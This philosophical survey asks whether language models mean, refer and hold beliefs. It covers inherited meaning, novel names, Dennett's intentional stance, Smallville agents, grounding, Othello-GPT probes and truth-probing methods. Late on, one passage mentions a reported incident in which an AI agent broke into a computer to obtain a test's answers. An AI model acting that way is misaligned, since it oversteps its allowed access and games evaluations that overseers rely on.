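- If the source text lacked P, would the output reliably lack P?

Lederman and Mahowald propose that, for a language model, P is intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Good grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but meaningless. Models pass the test because those trained on ordinary English nearly always produce intelligible English, while a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Intelligible output doesn't have to be true, so a model's statement that Shakespeare was born in 2023 is still meaningful.

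The test also answers some objections about how models process text. Baggio and Murphy note that the software behind GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that these fragments can carry the history of a word. But a photocopier responds only to patches of ink, and its copies still have meaning because it reliably turns words into words.

Ambiguous sentences are harder to account for, because the test doesn't show which meaning a model's sentence has inherited. "A bat is stuck in the window", for example, is intelligible in two ways. With a photocopy we can look for the original, but a network's use of "bat" comes from many sentences about animals and many about cricket. A bibliotechnist therefore has to say that the context and the network's response to it connect this use of the word to one group of originals and not the other. This explanation is reasonable,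 but it involves much more than copying.

### Names for new things

The inheritance view faces a more serious problem when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and give true facts about that person under a made-up name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was active in the French Revolution and the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, when the Committee's leaders fell from power. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Maximilien Robespierre. If so, the name cannot have inherited its reference, because nobody in the training text called Robespierre that.

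The example is open to doubt, because those facts also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. Something else would have to make Robespierre the referent, and it isn't obvious that the model had singled out either man.

Their other example avoids this difficulty. A model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name parts of it and then describe it using the names. Suppose it draws a castle and adds, "The tall tower is Orrin and the short one is Pell. Orrin has a flag." The word "tower" can inherit its meaning from earlier uses, but "Orrin" can't, because the tower it names did not exist until the model drew it. Yet if the flag is on the short tower, "Orrin has a flag" seems plainly false, and a user could point out the mistake. Lederman and Mahowald don't report a trial of this task, but they cite experiments in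 which models produced and edited pictures written in code.

Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They consider four other groups of people whose intentions a bibliotechnist might appeal to if the training text can't supply the reference.

- **Raters** train models to give helpful answers. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also do the task well enough.
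- **Designers** might have a general intention that covers new names, as the maker of a precise thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures that no one has ever thought about. But suppose that one team builds a network to measure how probable sentences are and another builds the same network as a chatbot. It would be odd if "Orrin" referred to a tower only in the second team's output. This is a problem for Wheeler's proposal too.
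- **Users** may intend the new name to refer to whatever the reply describes. But a program printing random words could, by a fluke, produce the same request, and the reply would still seem to refer.
- **Readers** might give the name its reference by interpreting it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that the right interpretation is the one that gives the reader most knowledge. But imagine a frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from it, although the croak is not an English word.

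Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers the most promising and don't claim to have refuted it. Their least convincing objection is the case of the random request, since a bibliotechnist can say that "Orrin" refers to nothing there. They have some sympathy with a bibliotechnist who says this about *all* names that models invent.

The problem disappears if the model has attitudes. On the standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for something, and a model that intended to call the tall tower Orrin would have introduced the name in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for an interpretationist, who ascribes attitudes wherever they explain behaviour well.

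Pepp's denial that reference requires intentions suggests another explanation, that the conversation itself fixes what the new name refers to. "The tall tower is Orrin" consists mainly of old words, and English has a convention for introducing names with such sentences. If a model can inherit the meaning of "tower", perhaps it can inherit that convention too. One objection is that naming is something people do, and saying the right words isn't always enough to do it. An actor who says the words for naming a ship on stage doesn't give any ship a name. But the castle tower's name goes into use. If the user types "Make Orrin taller" and the model redraws the right tower, "Orrin" works as a name for it, whatever the model did or didn't intend. Grindrod mentions a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that supports this: events after an utterance can help determine what it referred to. So novel reference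 gives a reason to take machine attitudes seriously only if these alternatives fail, and they look at least as good as the appeal to intentions.

### Doubts about reference

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) considers Koch's reliance on a causal theory of reference needlessly controversial. Baggio and Murphy doubt the theory more broadly, accepting that causal chains may work for names and for words like "water", but not for language in general. The history of the word "democracy" doesn't lead back to an object that someone once pointed at. "Here" normally picks out the speaker's location, and it is hard to say where a language model is. Lederman and Mahowald's account is less exposed to this objection than Koch's, because a copied word can inherit whatever meaning the original had, even if that meaning didn't consist in referring to a thing.

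Baggio and Murphy also question whether words refer at all, following P. F. Strawson's 1950 view that only people refer. They argue that readers of Luke's message and of the ants' trail receive the same marks, but readers of the message suspect an intention behind it. They think we would obviously learn nothing about reference from a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. But an externalist should agree, because those strings would have no history of use to pass on to the model.

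Baggio and Murphy also discuss two men hunting each other. It may be true that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John unathletically but skilfully. No single event could be both athletic and unathletic, or both skilful and not skilful, so they conclude that the sentences reflect human ways of thinking more than events in the world. An externalist can reply that there were two chases.

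Some of this disagreement comes from confusing the question of whether a speaker refers with the question of whether a word does. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald complain that Mandelkern and Linzen switch between the two without comment. Baggio and Murphy deny that a model or its words can refer, but they allow that its summary of some physics papers is *about* electrons. Their reason is practical. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, they want to be able to call the sentence false, not just false on one reader's interpretation.

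### True and false sentences without a believer

Frankish's chatbot once gave Paris as the place where Balzac married. If its words inherit their meaning from human language, that sentence was false before anyone read it, because it was about Balzac and Paris and he did not marry there. Checking a chatbot's facts is then like checking an encyclopedia's, since the reader doesn't supply the meaning, unlike someone who finds messages in the clouds. Davidson could agree, since he granted that an interrogator may find meaning in a machine's sentences even when the machine means nothing by them.

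But a false sentence doesn't have to come from a false belief. When the name-swapping program prints "Plato was born in 1564", nobody has made a mistake about Plato. Likewise, a photocopier can copy a biography containing hundreds of truths without believing any of them. Koch's argument doesn't require models to have mental states, which is why he could assume from the start that they have none. Inherited meaning isn't evidence against belief either, since Ana got almost all her words from other people and still believes that it will rain.

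## The view that AI systems have beliefs and desires

Lederman and Mahowald thought that the names models invent give an interpretationist some reason to credit models with attitudes. Other philosophers think there are much more general reasons to do so, but they disagree about what a belief is, and so about what evidence would show that a machine has one. Dennett looks for a pattern in what a system does, while functionalists also ask how the system produces its behaviour.

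### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances, and Frankish applies them to chatbots. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to a thing's parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what someone designed it to do. Ana can use this stance to predict that her alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and predict that it will act accordingly. A thirsty deer that can see a pond will probably walk towards it, unless it believes that there is a wolf in the reeds.

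For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, in a wide range of cases, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To avoid finding believers everywhere, he adds that we should use the intentional stance only where the other two stances would not, in practice, predict as well. We could say that a boulder stays put because it wants to, but physics predicts this just as well. By contrast, nobody could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing its circuits, and knowing what its makers designed it for tells us only that the move will be legal and probably good. Its opponent can predict the move better by asking whether it wants her bishop and whether it thinks she will give up her queen.

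Dennett thinks the intentional stance picks out real patterns in the computer's moves, which someone who refused to use the stance would miss, so he doesn't treat belief as a useful fiction. But he thinks the computer can have beliefs even if no part of it stores a sentence such as "I should take the bishop".

Frankish thinks that language models pass Dennett's test. From the design stance, we can predict that a chatbot will reply appropriately, but not what it will say. He says we would be in the same position with a model trained on a language we don't know. To predict that ChatGPT will recommend Berdychiv to a Balzac fan, we have to understand the question and work out what someone who believed that Balzac married there would answer.

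Ana could make the same prediction by asking what a helpful, well-informed person would type, without supposing that the model believes anything. Frankish can respond that if her method keeps working, the model's replies have the pattern that Dennett calls belief. Anyone who accepts Dennett's account has no good answer to this, but those who take beliefs to be internal states will still want to know what produces the pattern.

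It is also unclear what the model's beliefs would be about. Frankish considers the suggestion that they are about sentences, so that ChatGPT believes only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good move in the chat game. He suspects that this interpretation would predict the same replies as one on which the model has beliefs about Balzac, and concludes that, on a shallow theory, the two interpretations would say the same thing in different ways. This seems wrong, because the beliefs have different truth conditions. By Frankish's rules, a good move has to be truthful or well-evidenced. If every biographer had made the same mistake about the wedding, the belief about the game could be true even though the belief about Balzac was false.

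Frankish attributes to models only one basic desire, to play this language game, so he thinks they perform only one kind of intentional action, making a move in it. On his view, they don't assert, advise, warn or apologise. The same desire might explain what people say, but it wouldn't predict what else they do. A pharmacist who says "Don't take these with alcohol" may also label the bottle and telephone the patient's doctor, whereas a chatbot only types the warning.

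An agent with tools might cancel the prescription as well. By Dennett's standard, we should then credit it with a desire about the patient if that predicts its behaviour better than crediting it with a love of chatting. Frankish would object that the agent has no needs that such a desire could serve. But *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dennett tells us to work out a system's desires from its place in the world and its *purpose*. Developers can give an agent a purpose even if it has no needs.

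### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations using a database of every possible exchange. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the matching entry and prints the reply that programmers chose in advance. We could predict what the machine will say by treating it as if it had beliefs, just as we could with a person. Yet it seems to believe nothing, since the programmers did all the thinking when they chose the replies.

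A defender of Dennett can point out that no one could build it. If a conversation is 100 tokens long and only ten tokens would make sense at each point, the number of possible conversations is

10¹⁰⁰,

while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine that could exist must produce its replies in some more economical way. This explains why good conversation may be decent evidence of thought in practice, but it doesn't rescue the claim that being predictable as a believer is *all there is* to being one.

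An interpretationist can instead add a condition that excludes lookup tables. The philosopher William Child calls such views supplemented interpretationism, as opposed to pure interpretationism. With such a condition, we can no longer tell from something's behaviour alone whether it has beliefs.

Language models are not lookup tables like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that isn't in their training data. So Block's machine is a reason to examine how models produce their answers, but not to think they have no beliefs.

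Functionalists hold that what makes something a particular mental state is the part it plays in a larger system. Ana's belief that rain is coming results from seeing clouds, combines with her desire for dry washing, and leads her to go outside. On this view, a state that played the same part in a machine would be the same belief. Block's machine has no such state, because each entry leads to one reply and never combines with any other entry.

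### An agent that stores its plans in English

Frankish says that people commit themselves to sentences and then act on them. For example, someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, doesn't eat the crackers. He thinks chatbots only manipulate sentences and never act on them in this way. But some AI agents do act on sentences they have stored. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that such agents have beliefs and desires on almost every major theory.

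Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident consists of a language model (GPT-3.5), a program, and a file of English sentences called a memory stream. The researchers gave each resident a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program then runs a loop.

1. **Observing.** The program describes the resident's surroundings in English and adds the description to the memory stream. These sentences play the part of beliefs.
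2. **Selecting.** The stream soon becomes long, so the program asks the language model how important each memory is and which ones matter now.
3. **Reflecting.** The program asks the model for general conclusions about the resident's values and relationships. These also go into the stream, and act as more general beliefs.
4. **Planning.** The model receives the selected memories and the resident's goals, and writes a plan for the day. The goals play the part of desires, and the plan plays the part of an intention.
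5. **Acting.** The resident follows the plan, revises it if something unexpected happens, and the loop starts again.

One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident met all the others, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that unless we ascribe this goal to the resident, we would have trouble explaining how these conversations were related or why a party gradually took shape. An interpretationist therefore has good reason to ascribe the goal, and so does anyone else who holds a shallow theory of belief and desire.

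Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also apply a more demanding test, taken from Jerry Fodor. He held that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet three conditions: they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; they have causal powers; and the ordinary generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of them, for example that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The sentences in the memory stream seem to meet all three. "The café is closed today" is true or false, its presence there affects where the resident goes, and we can predict the resident's behaviour from its stored observations and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

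The argument is most open to objection at its first condition. A shopping list also consists of sentences or phrases that the world can match or fail to match, and it both affects and predicts what the shopper buys. But the list isn't her desire for butter. It guides her only because she can read it, and its words have meaning because people use them to express thoughts. Fodor himself explained the meaning of public language by the content of thought. If the resident's file is like the list, it has the kind of content Fodor wanted only if the language model understands what it reads. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the memory stream belongs to the system in a way that a list in a pocket does not, since the resident could hardly do anything without it. But this is a claim about the file's function, and a shopper with no memory would depend just as heavily on her list.

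The second difficulty concerns desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for the resident's desire is a stored sentence of the form "You desire that there is a party". On its face, this sentence describes a desire, so it has the direction of fit of a belief. The way the program uses the sentence could make it a desire, because the planning step treats the party as something to bring about. If the programmers deleted that step, the sentence would only describe the resident.

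Functionalists can accept that AI systems have desires, because they define a desire by what it does. They still disagree about how closely a machine has to resemble a person. David Lewis took his definition from common-sense psychology, which the Smallville program follows closely. Psychofunctionalists take theirs from the scientific study of human minds, and they may deny that Smallville's agents have beliefs because the agents are built so differently from humans. Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief, so he would treat an agent with all the other dispositions but no experiences as a borderline case.

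Even someone who grants that the resident pursues a party may doubt that it wants one. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. In an example from Warren Quinn, a man is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off, though nothing about doing so need appeal to him. The distinction also applies to systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward. Patrick Butlin has discussed whether such systems are genuine agents. Even if they are, they could pursue goals without being attracted to them, like the man in Quinn's example.

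Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning from its basic goals. This would distinguish the Smallville resident's party invitations from mere habit, but it doesn't explain what makes an agent attracted to the basic goals themselves. Quinn's man, who turns on every radio he sees, could reason carefully about where to buy batteries, and his interest in radios would be just as odd. The same problem arises for the Smallville resident, whose basic goal is a sentence that a researcher typed.

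### The whole-hog argument

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we can recognise that something has beliefs without a theory of belief. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", as quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they deny that their argument presupposes functionalism.

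1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Nothing can answer a question without understanding it, having beliefs about the answer and intending to give it.
3. Nothing can have those attitudes without having many others.
4. Therefore ChatGPT has a wide range of beliefs, intentions and other attitudes.

Cappelen and Dever intend premise 1 as a plain observation. When we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, we can see that it understands and answers, just as we can with a person whose brain we have never examined. Premises 2 and 3 express holism. Since answering makes no sense apart from a network of attitudes, Cappelen and Dever think that whatever justifies us in ascribing the answer also justifies ascribing the network.

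Cappelen and Dever argue that people aren't speaking loosely when they say that ChatGPT answered them. People readily retract loose talk when pressed. If Ana says that she got home at six, for example, she will admit that it was four minutes past. Talk about chatbots, they argue, doesn't fit this pattern. They also reject the idea that users are only pretending.

They may be right about both points and still not have established what they need, because people also say, literally, that a calculator answered 56 when they typed 7 × 8. If answering means only producing a suitable response to a question, premise 1 is obviously true but premise 2 is false, since the calculator intends nothing. If answering requires understanding and intention, premise 2 is true, but then we can't simply observe that ChatGPT answers, because Block's lookup table would look the same to its users. Premise 1 is therefore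 the weakest premise when read in the demanding sense the rest of the argument requires.

Cappelen and Dever can reply that a sceptic who distrusts this observation should distrust it with people too. But a method that works well in one setting can fail in another. DeVita makes a similar point about the human ability to read minds. It probably evolved for inferring the mental states of other creatures with brains like ours, so its success with them doesn't guarantee that it works on machines. It may still work on machines, but we need an independent check.

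Their criticism of some common sceptical arguments is stronger. Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the step from "ChatGPT predicts text" to "ChatGPT *just* predicts text". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but that doesn't make it worthless. They also deny that bizarre mistakes prove there is no mind. Small children make things up and walk off mid-conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have thoughts and wishes.

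They are less convincing against a more careful sceptic, who claims that text prediction explains *everything* the system does. Cappelen and Dever present this sceptic with a dilemma. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that the model understands nothing. But the sceptic can describe what needs explaining neutrally. Both sides can agree that the model prints "Paris" when someone types a question about the capital of France, then ask whether the best explanation of this involves belief. The sceptic would still have to supply the explanation, and as Cappelen and Dever point out, nobody can yet explain all of a model's relevant behaviour by statistical prediction alone.

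### A more cautious verdict

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) check whether language models meet the conditions for belief and desire in existing theories. They think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations of the world. But beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

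One objection is that a language model on its own can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters much, because developers have connected models to robot arms, and because we would readily ascribe beliefs and desires to a person whose whole life took place in written messages. As an example of action in text, they cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, the first player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the second accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. GPT-3 made more generous offers as first player after it had played as second player. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as second player after it had played as first player.

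Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. That reading is generous, because although a player who wants money might offer more after learning how a low offer looks to the other player, earlier text in a conversation also influences a model's later text in many other ways. A more informative test would change the rules so that rejected offers cost the first player nothing. A player who had offered more to avoid rejection should then start offering less. The experiments also used models that are now several generations old.

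The philosopher Grace Helton raises another doubt. She argues that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence, because we ought to revise our beliefs when the evidence demands it, and nobody is obliged to do the impossible. A chatbot's network stays fixed after training, so it may seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. If Ana tells a chatbot that her flight now leaves from Milan, it can take this into account until the conversation ends. They add that people forget things too. Losing every correction at the end of every conversation is much more drastic, however. They also suggest that perhaps a model has beliefs only while it is processing text, and what its fixed connections store falls short of belief. ChatGPT would then believe that Balzac married in Berdychiv while it was answering a question about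 the wedding, but not when it was idle.

Instability is the threat that worries Goldstein and Levinstein most. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that a desire to write poetry in one conversation would not conflict with a desire to win at chess in another. But an agent that exists for only one conversation gives an interpreter little behaviour to explain, which weakens the case for ascribing goals to it. In the version of the paper published in 2026, they still say that the data are not decisive.

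### Whether the intentional stance ascribes too much

DeVita thinks it is a mistake to use words like "believe" and "want" for these systems at all. In his view, these words bring in assumptions about brains, motives and feelings that don't hold for machines. He thinks it is inaccurate to explain a robot vacuum cleaner's route by saying that the machine wants to find the dust, even if every prediction based on that explanation is correct.

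As a compromise, David Chalmers has proposed that a system has *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires* if interpreting it in terms of beliefs and desires makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it. This leaves open whether the system has genuine beliefs and desires. Chalmers has also proposed a broader category of generalised attitudes. DeVita objects that attributing quasi-beliefs describes behaviour in psychological language but gives no information about the computations behind it, which may be rich in ways that human psychology has no words for.

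He proposes to replace both vocabularies with "cognitive graphs", which connect a query to a base of information and then to an output. In a K-state, which resembles knowledge, the system finds the relevant information and gives a single true answer. In a B-state, which resembles belief, the output comes with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. In a D-state, which resembles desire, the system ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal and gives the highest-ranked one.

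These definitions avoid talk of feelings and motives, but they are very easy to satisfy. A library catalogue that returns three books with a relevance score for each comes close to having a B-state. The definition of a D-state mentions a goal, so it can't help us tell whether a system has goals of its own or only ones that people attribute to it. DeVita's complaint about ordinary words has less force against Dennett than against other philosophers. Dennett never meant that a believer must have any particular internal machinery, so he wouldn't be claiming that the vacuum cleaner has a brain state like ours. He would ask whether "it wants to find the dust" helps us predict anything that a description of its program doesn't.

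The same question arises when people investigate what AI agents have done. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a report on an incident involving AI agents and explained the agents' conduct partly by their motives. Whether such an explanation is useful depends on what it would lead us to expect. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue that we ascribe mental states to one another because this simplifies a very complicated mechanism and lets us predict what people will do.

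Suppose an investigator says that an agent broke into a computer because it wanted the answers to a test. We would expect the agent to stop searching once it had the answers, and to ignore a second computer that contained only the marking rules. If it went straight for the marking rules, the investigator was wrong about its motive. If she would have named the same motive whatever the agent did, saying that it "wanted" the answers adds nothing to a list of the commands it ran. DeVita could restate a successful explanation as a ranking of outputs, but he would have to rank them by the same goal to get the same predictions.

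## Whether models have internal states that can be true or false

An investigator who explains an AI agent's break-in by what the agent wanted is reasoning from its behaviour. Anyone who thinks beliefs are internal states must also look inside the network for a state that can be true or false. A weather station's recording of "It is raining" can be false only because of what the words mean in English. A pattern of activity in a network has truth conditions of its own only if something other than a reader determines what would make it true or false.

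### Why correlation is not representation

Millière and Buckner discuss a state in a frog's brain that flies usually trigger, though bees sometimes do too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee. The same goes for anything else that triggers the state, so this kind of theory rules out error. The state would carry information about its cause the way smoke carries information about fire, without being able to misrepresent it.

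The usual remedy is to ask what function the state serves. Natural selection kept a certain state in frogs because it helped them catch flies, so when a bee triggers it, the state has failed to perform its function. Learning can also give a state a function, by strengthening whatever helps a creature succeed at a task. In both cases the state's history determines what counts as an error, whereas an engineer has to decide that for a thermostat.

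The remedy is incomplete. In a pond where most small dark moving things are flies, a state that responds to small dark moving things will help an animal catch plenty of flies. If the state's function is to detect such things, responding to a bee is not a mistake. Philosophers disagree about how to decide whether the function is to detect flies or small dark moving things, and the same difficulty arises for language models.

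### Whether training can select for facts about the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that training can give a model's internal states functions that concern the world. It distinguishes five things called "grounding". Four of them connect a representation to something that itself needs a meaning, such as sensory images, other words, a conversation partner's concepts or a database. The fifth, referential grounding, connects it to the thing it is about. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

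On their account, referential grounding has two requirements. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think text meets the first requirement, because people wrote it in response to the world. The link is indirect, but people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

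The second requirement is harder to meet, because developers first train a network to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's objection that prediction seems unsuited to giving internal states functions that concern the world. Suppose the training text includes a novel that says Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training rewards the network for predicting "Sydney" there. An internal state that helps it do so has performed its function, even though Sydney is not the capital of the real Australia.

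Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that developers also train most chatbots on the rankings of human raters, whose standards typically include truthfulness. Truthfulness depends on how things are, so producing true statements becomes one of the model's functions. They call this an ultimate function, which the model performs through the proximate function of predicting the next token. An answer that wrongly places Balzac's wedding in Paris then counts as a failure even if "Paris" was a likely next word.

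But raters can reward only what they take to be true. If they all shared a mistake about the wedding, training would strengthen the mistaken answer. So we could say that the function is to produce statements that raters accept, just as we could say that the frog's state detects small dark moving things. The best reply is that raters often accept an answer because they have checked it, and then its truth helps to explain why training strengthened the states behind it. This reply works for sums and capital cities but works badly where raters judge by tone. It would be more convincing for training in which a program runs the model's code and rewards only code that works.

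A critic might also object that training on prediction produced these states and feedback only preserved them. This objection is less serious, since natural selection also preserves what mutation has produced.

On their account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, fails the second requirement because its training doesn't seem to give it any function beyond matching the two. The language model in the SayCan robot doesn't qualify merely by being in a robot, because it wasn't trained on whether the robot's actions succeeded. An agent in a virtual room does qualify, because it learned that a certain object was called a "dax" and received rewards for picking up the right thing when told to. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics,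 whose training links perception and action to success in the same way.

One reader of that post objected that an industrial controller also has internal states that people tuned for success. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they claim only that a language model's states represent things in the way cells in the visual cortex represent edges. Those cells don't know anything about edges. Even if the argument succeeds, a model's state could be false without being a belief.

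### Two tests for an internal representation

A probe can show that a state carries information, provided that it also works on new examples. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers intervene by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes as we would expect if the state had the supposed content. For example, erasing information about grammatical number disrupted verb agreement.

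Millière and Buckner describe a further test for error that applies once we have a theory of what the state is supposed to track. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If it has misrepresented the subject as plural, a probe should classify its activity as plural. Researchers can then shift that activity towards singular without changing anything else. If the model now writes "is", we have evidence that a false internal state caused the mistake.

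### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if D4 holds a white disc and E4 a black one, Black can play on an empty C4 and turn the disc on D4 black.

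Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves such as C4 and H6. They gave it no information about the rules, discs or board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. On test games that began with the fourth, its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

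They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple linear probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. More complex probes got the error down to 1.7 per cent. A complex probe might compute the position from the moves itself, so Li and colleagues also tried it on an untrained network, where it was wrong about 25 per cent of the time. Even an untrained network therefore preserves a good deal of information about the position, and only the fall from that error rate to 1.7 per cent can be credited to training.

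Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour. Probes that classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. A black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, even though its colour hasn't changed. If this state has content, it presents the disc as "mine" or "yours", much as Ana can think of the same storm as Storm Dora or as the storm over the hills.

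Li and colleagues intervened by altering the activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. In the example above, if the network now treats D4 as black, it should stop predicting C4, unless another line makes that move legal. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted wrong and missing moves. Across 1,000 cases, they found an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. In another 1,000 cases, with positions that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity.

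After such an intervention, the network's state is false of the game it has been following, and this explains which illegal moves it predicts. That is strong evidence that the network has a state that can be true or false, but much weaker evidence that models have such states about the world outside text, because the random games had no physical board and the list of moves determines the position. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a game has its own world, with pieces and rules that are not part of language, and that predicting moves well requires tracking it. We can accept this and still doubt that the result extends to Balzac. Every biography could be wrong about where he married, so text doesn't determine that fact the way the moves determine which discs are black.

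Later work complicates the idea that Othello-GPT contains a model of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full position appears. Altering its internal board state still changed its predictions at this stage, so the network was still using that state. Millière and Buckner report more recent evidence that the network seems to work out the position by combining many local rules instead of following a single procedure. Each rule covers a small part of the board, and some of them conflict.

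A state can be true or false even if the network computes it with piecemeal rules. A player may use a rule of thumb to work out who owns D4 and still be right or wrong. But the rules are evidence against the network having a single, consistent picture of the whole board. Millière and Buckner also see no evidence that the network uses its board states to try out future moves.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including the newer Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and they learned very similar features. Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99 per cent accuracy with a method that needs no labelled examples. So the result doesn't depend on one small network, though it concerns only Othello.

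### The search for a marker of truth

A probe for D4 says nothing about Balzac. Some researchers have therefore looked for a single pattern of activity that marks statements on any subject as true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way of doing this without telling the probe which statements are true, called contrast-consistent search. They take a question, such as whether Rome is in Italy, and give the network two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". They also remove the average difference between "yes" and "no" versions, so that the probe can't just read the last word. The probe then assigns each version a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", and training adjusts it to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

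consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first penalty is low when the two numbers add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that always gave 0.5. The second penalty rules this out by pushing one of the numbers towards 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
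| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same sum, so the method can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, and researchers have to do that some other way. A deeper problem is that many properties other than truth also belong to exactly one of a statement and its negation. For example, usually only one of the two is something most people would accept, or something an encyclopedia would print. A probe for either property would have low penalties. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, likewise expect many structures in a network to show roughly the coherence that such methods test for.

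In another paper from 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular probing methods on negation. According to Millière and Buckner, probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so these probes had probably learned something, perhaps which words go together. Since "Paris" goes with "France", such a probe would correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but it would wrongly label "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false.

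*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and sets out to test this on models from Llama-2-7B to the larger and newer Llama-3.1-70B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the layer matters too. Probes trained on simple factual statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. Between layers 4 and 10, they labeled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true, but they classified negated statements well in the middle layers.

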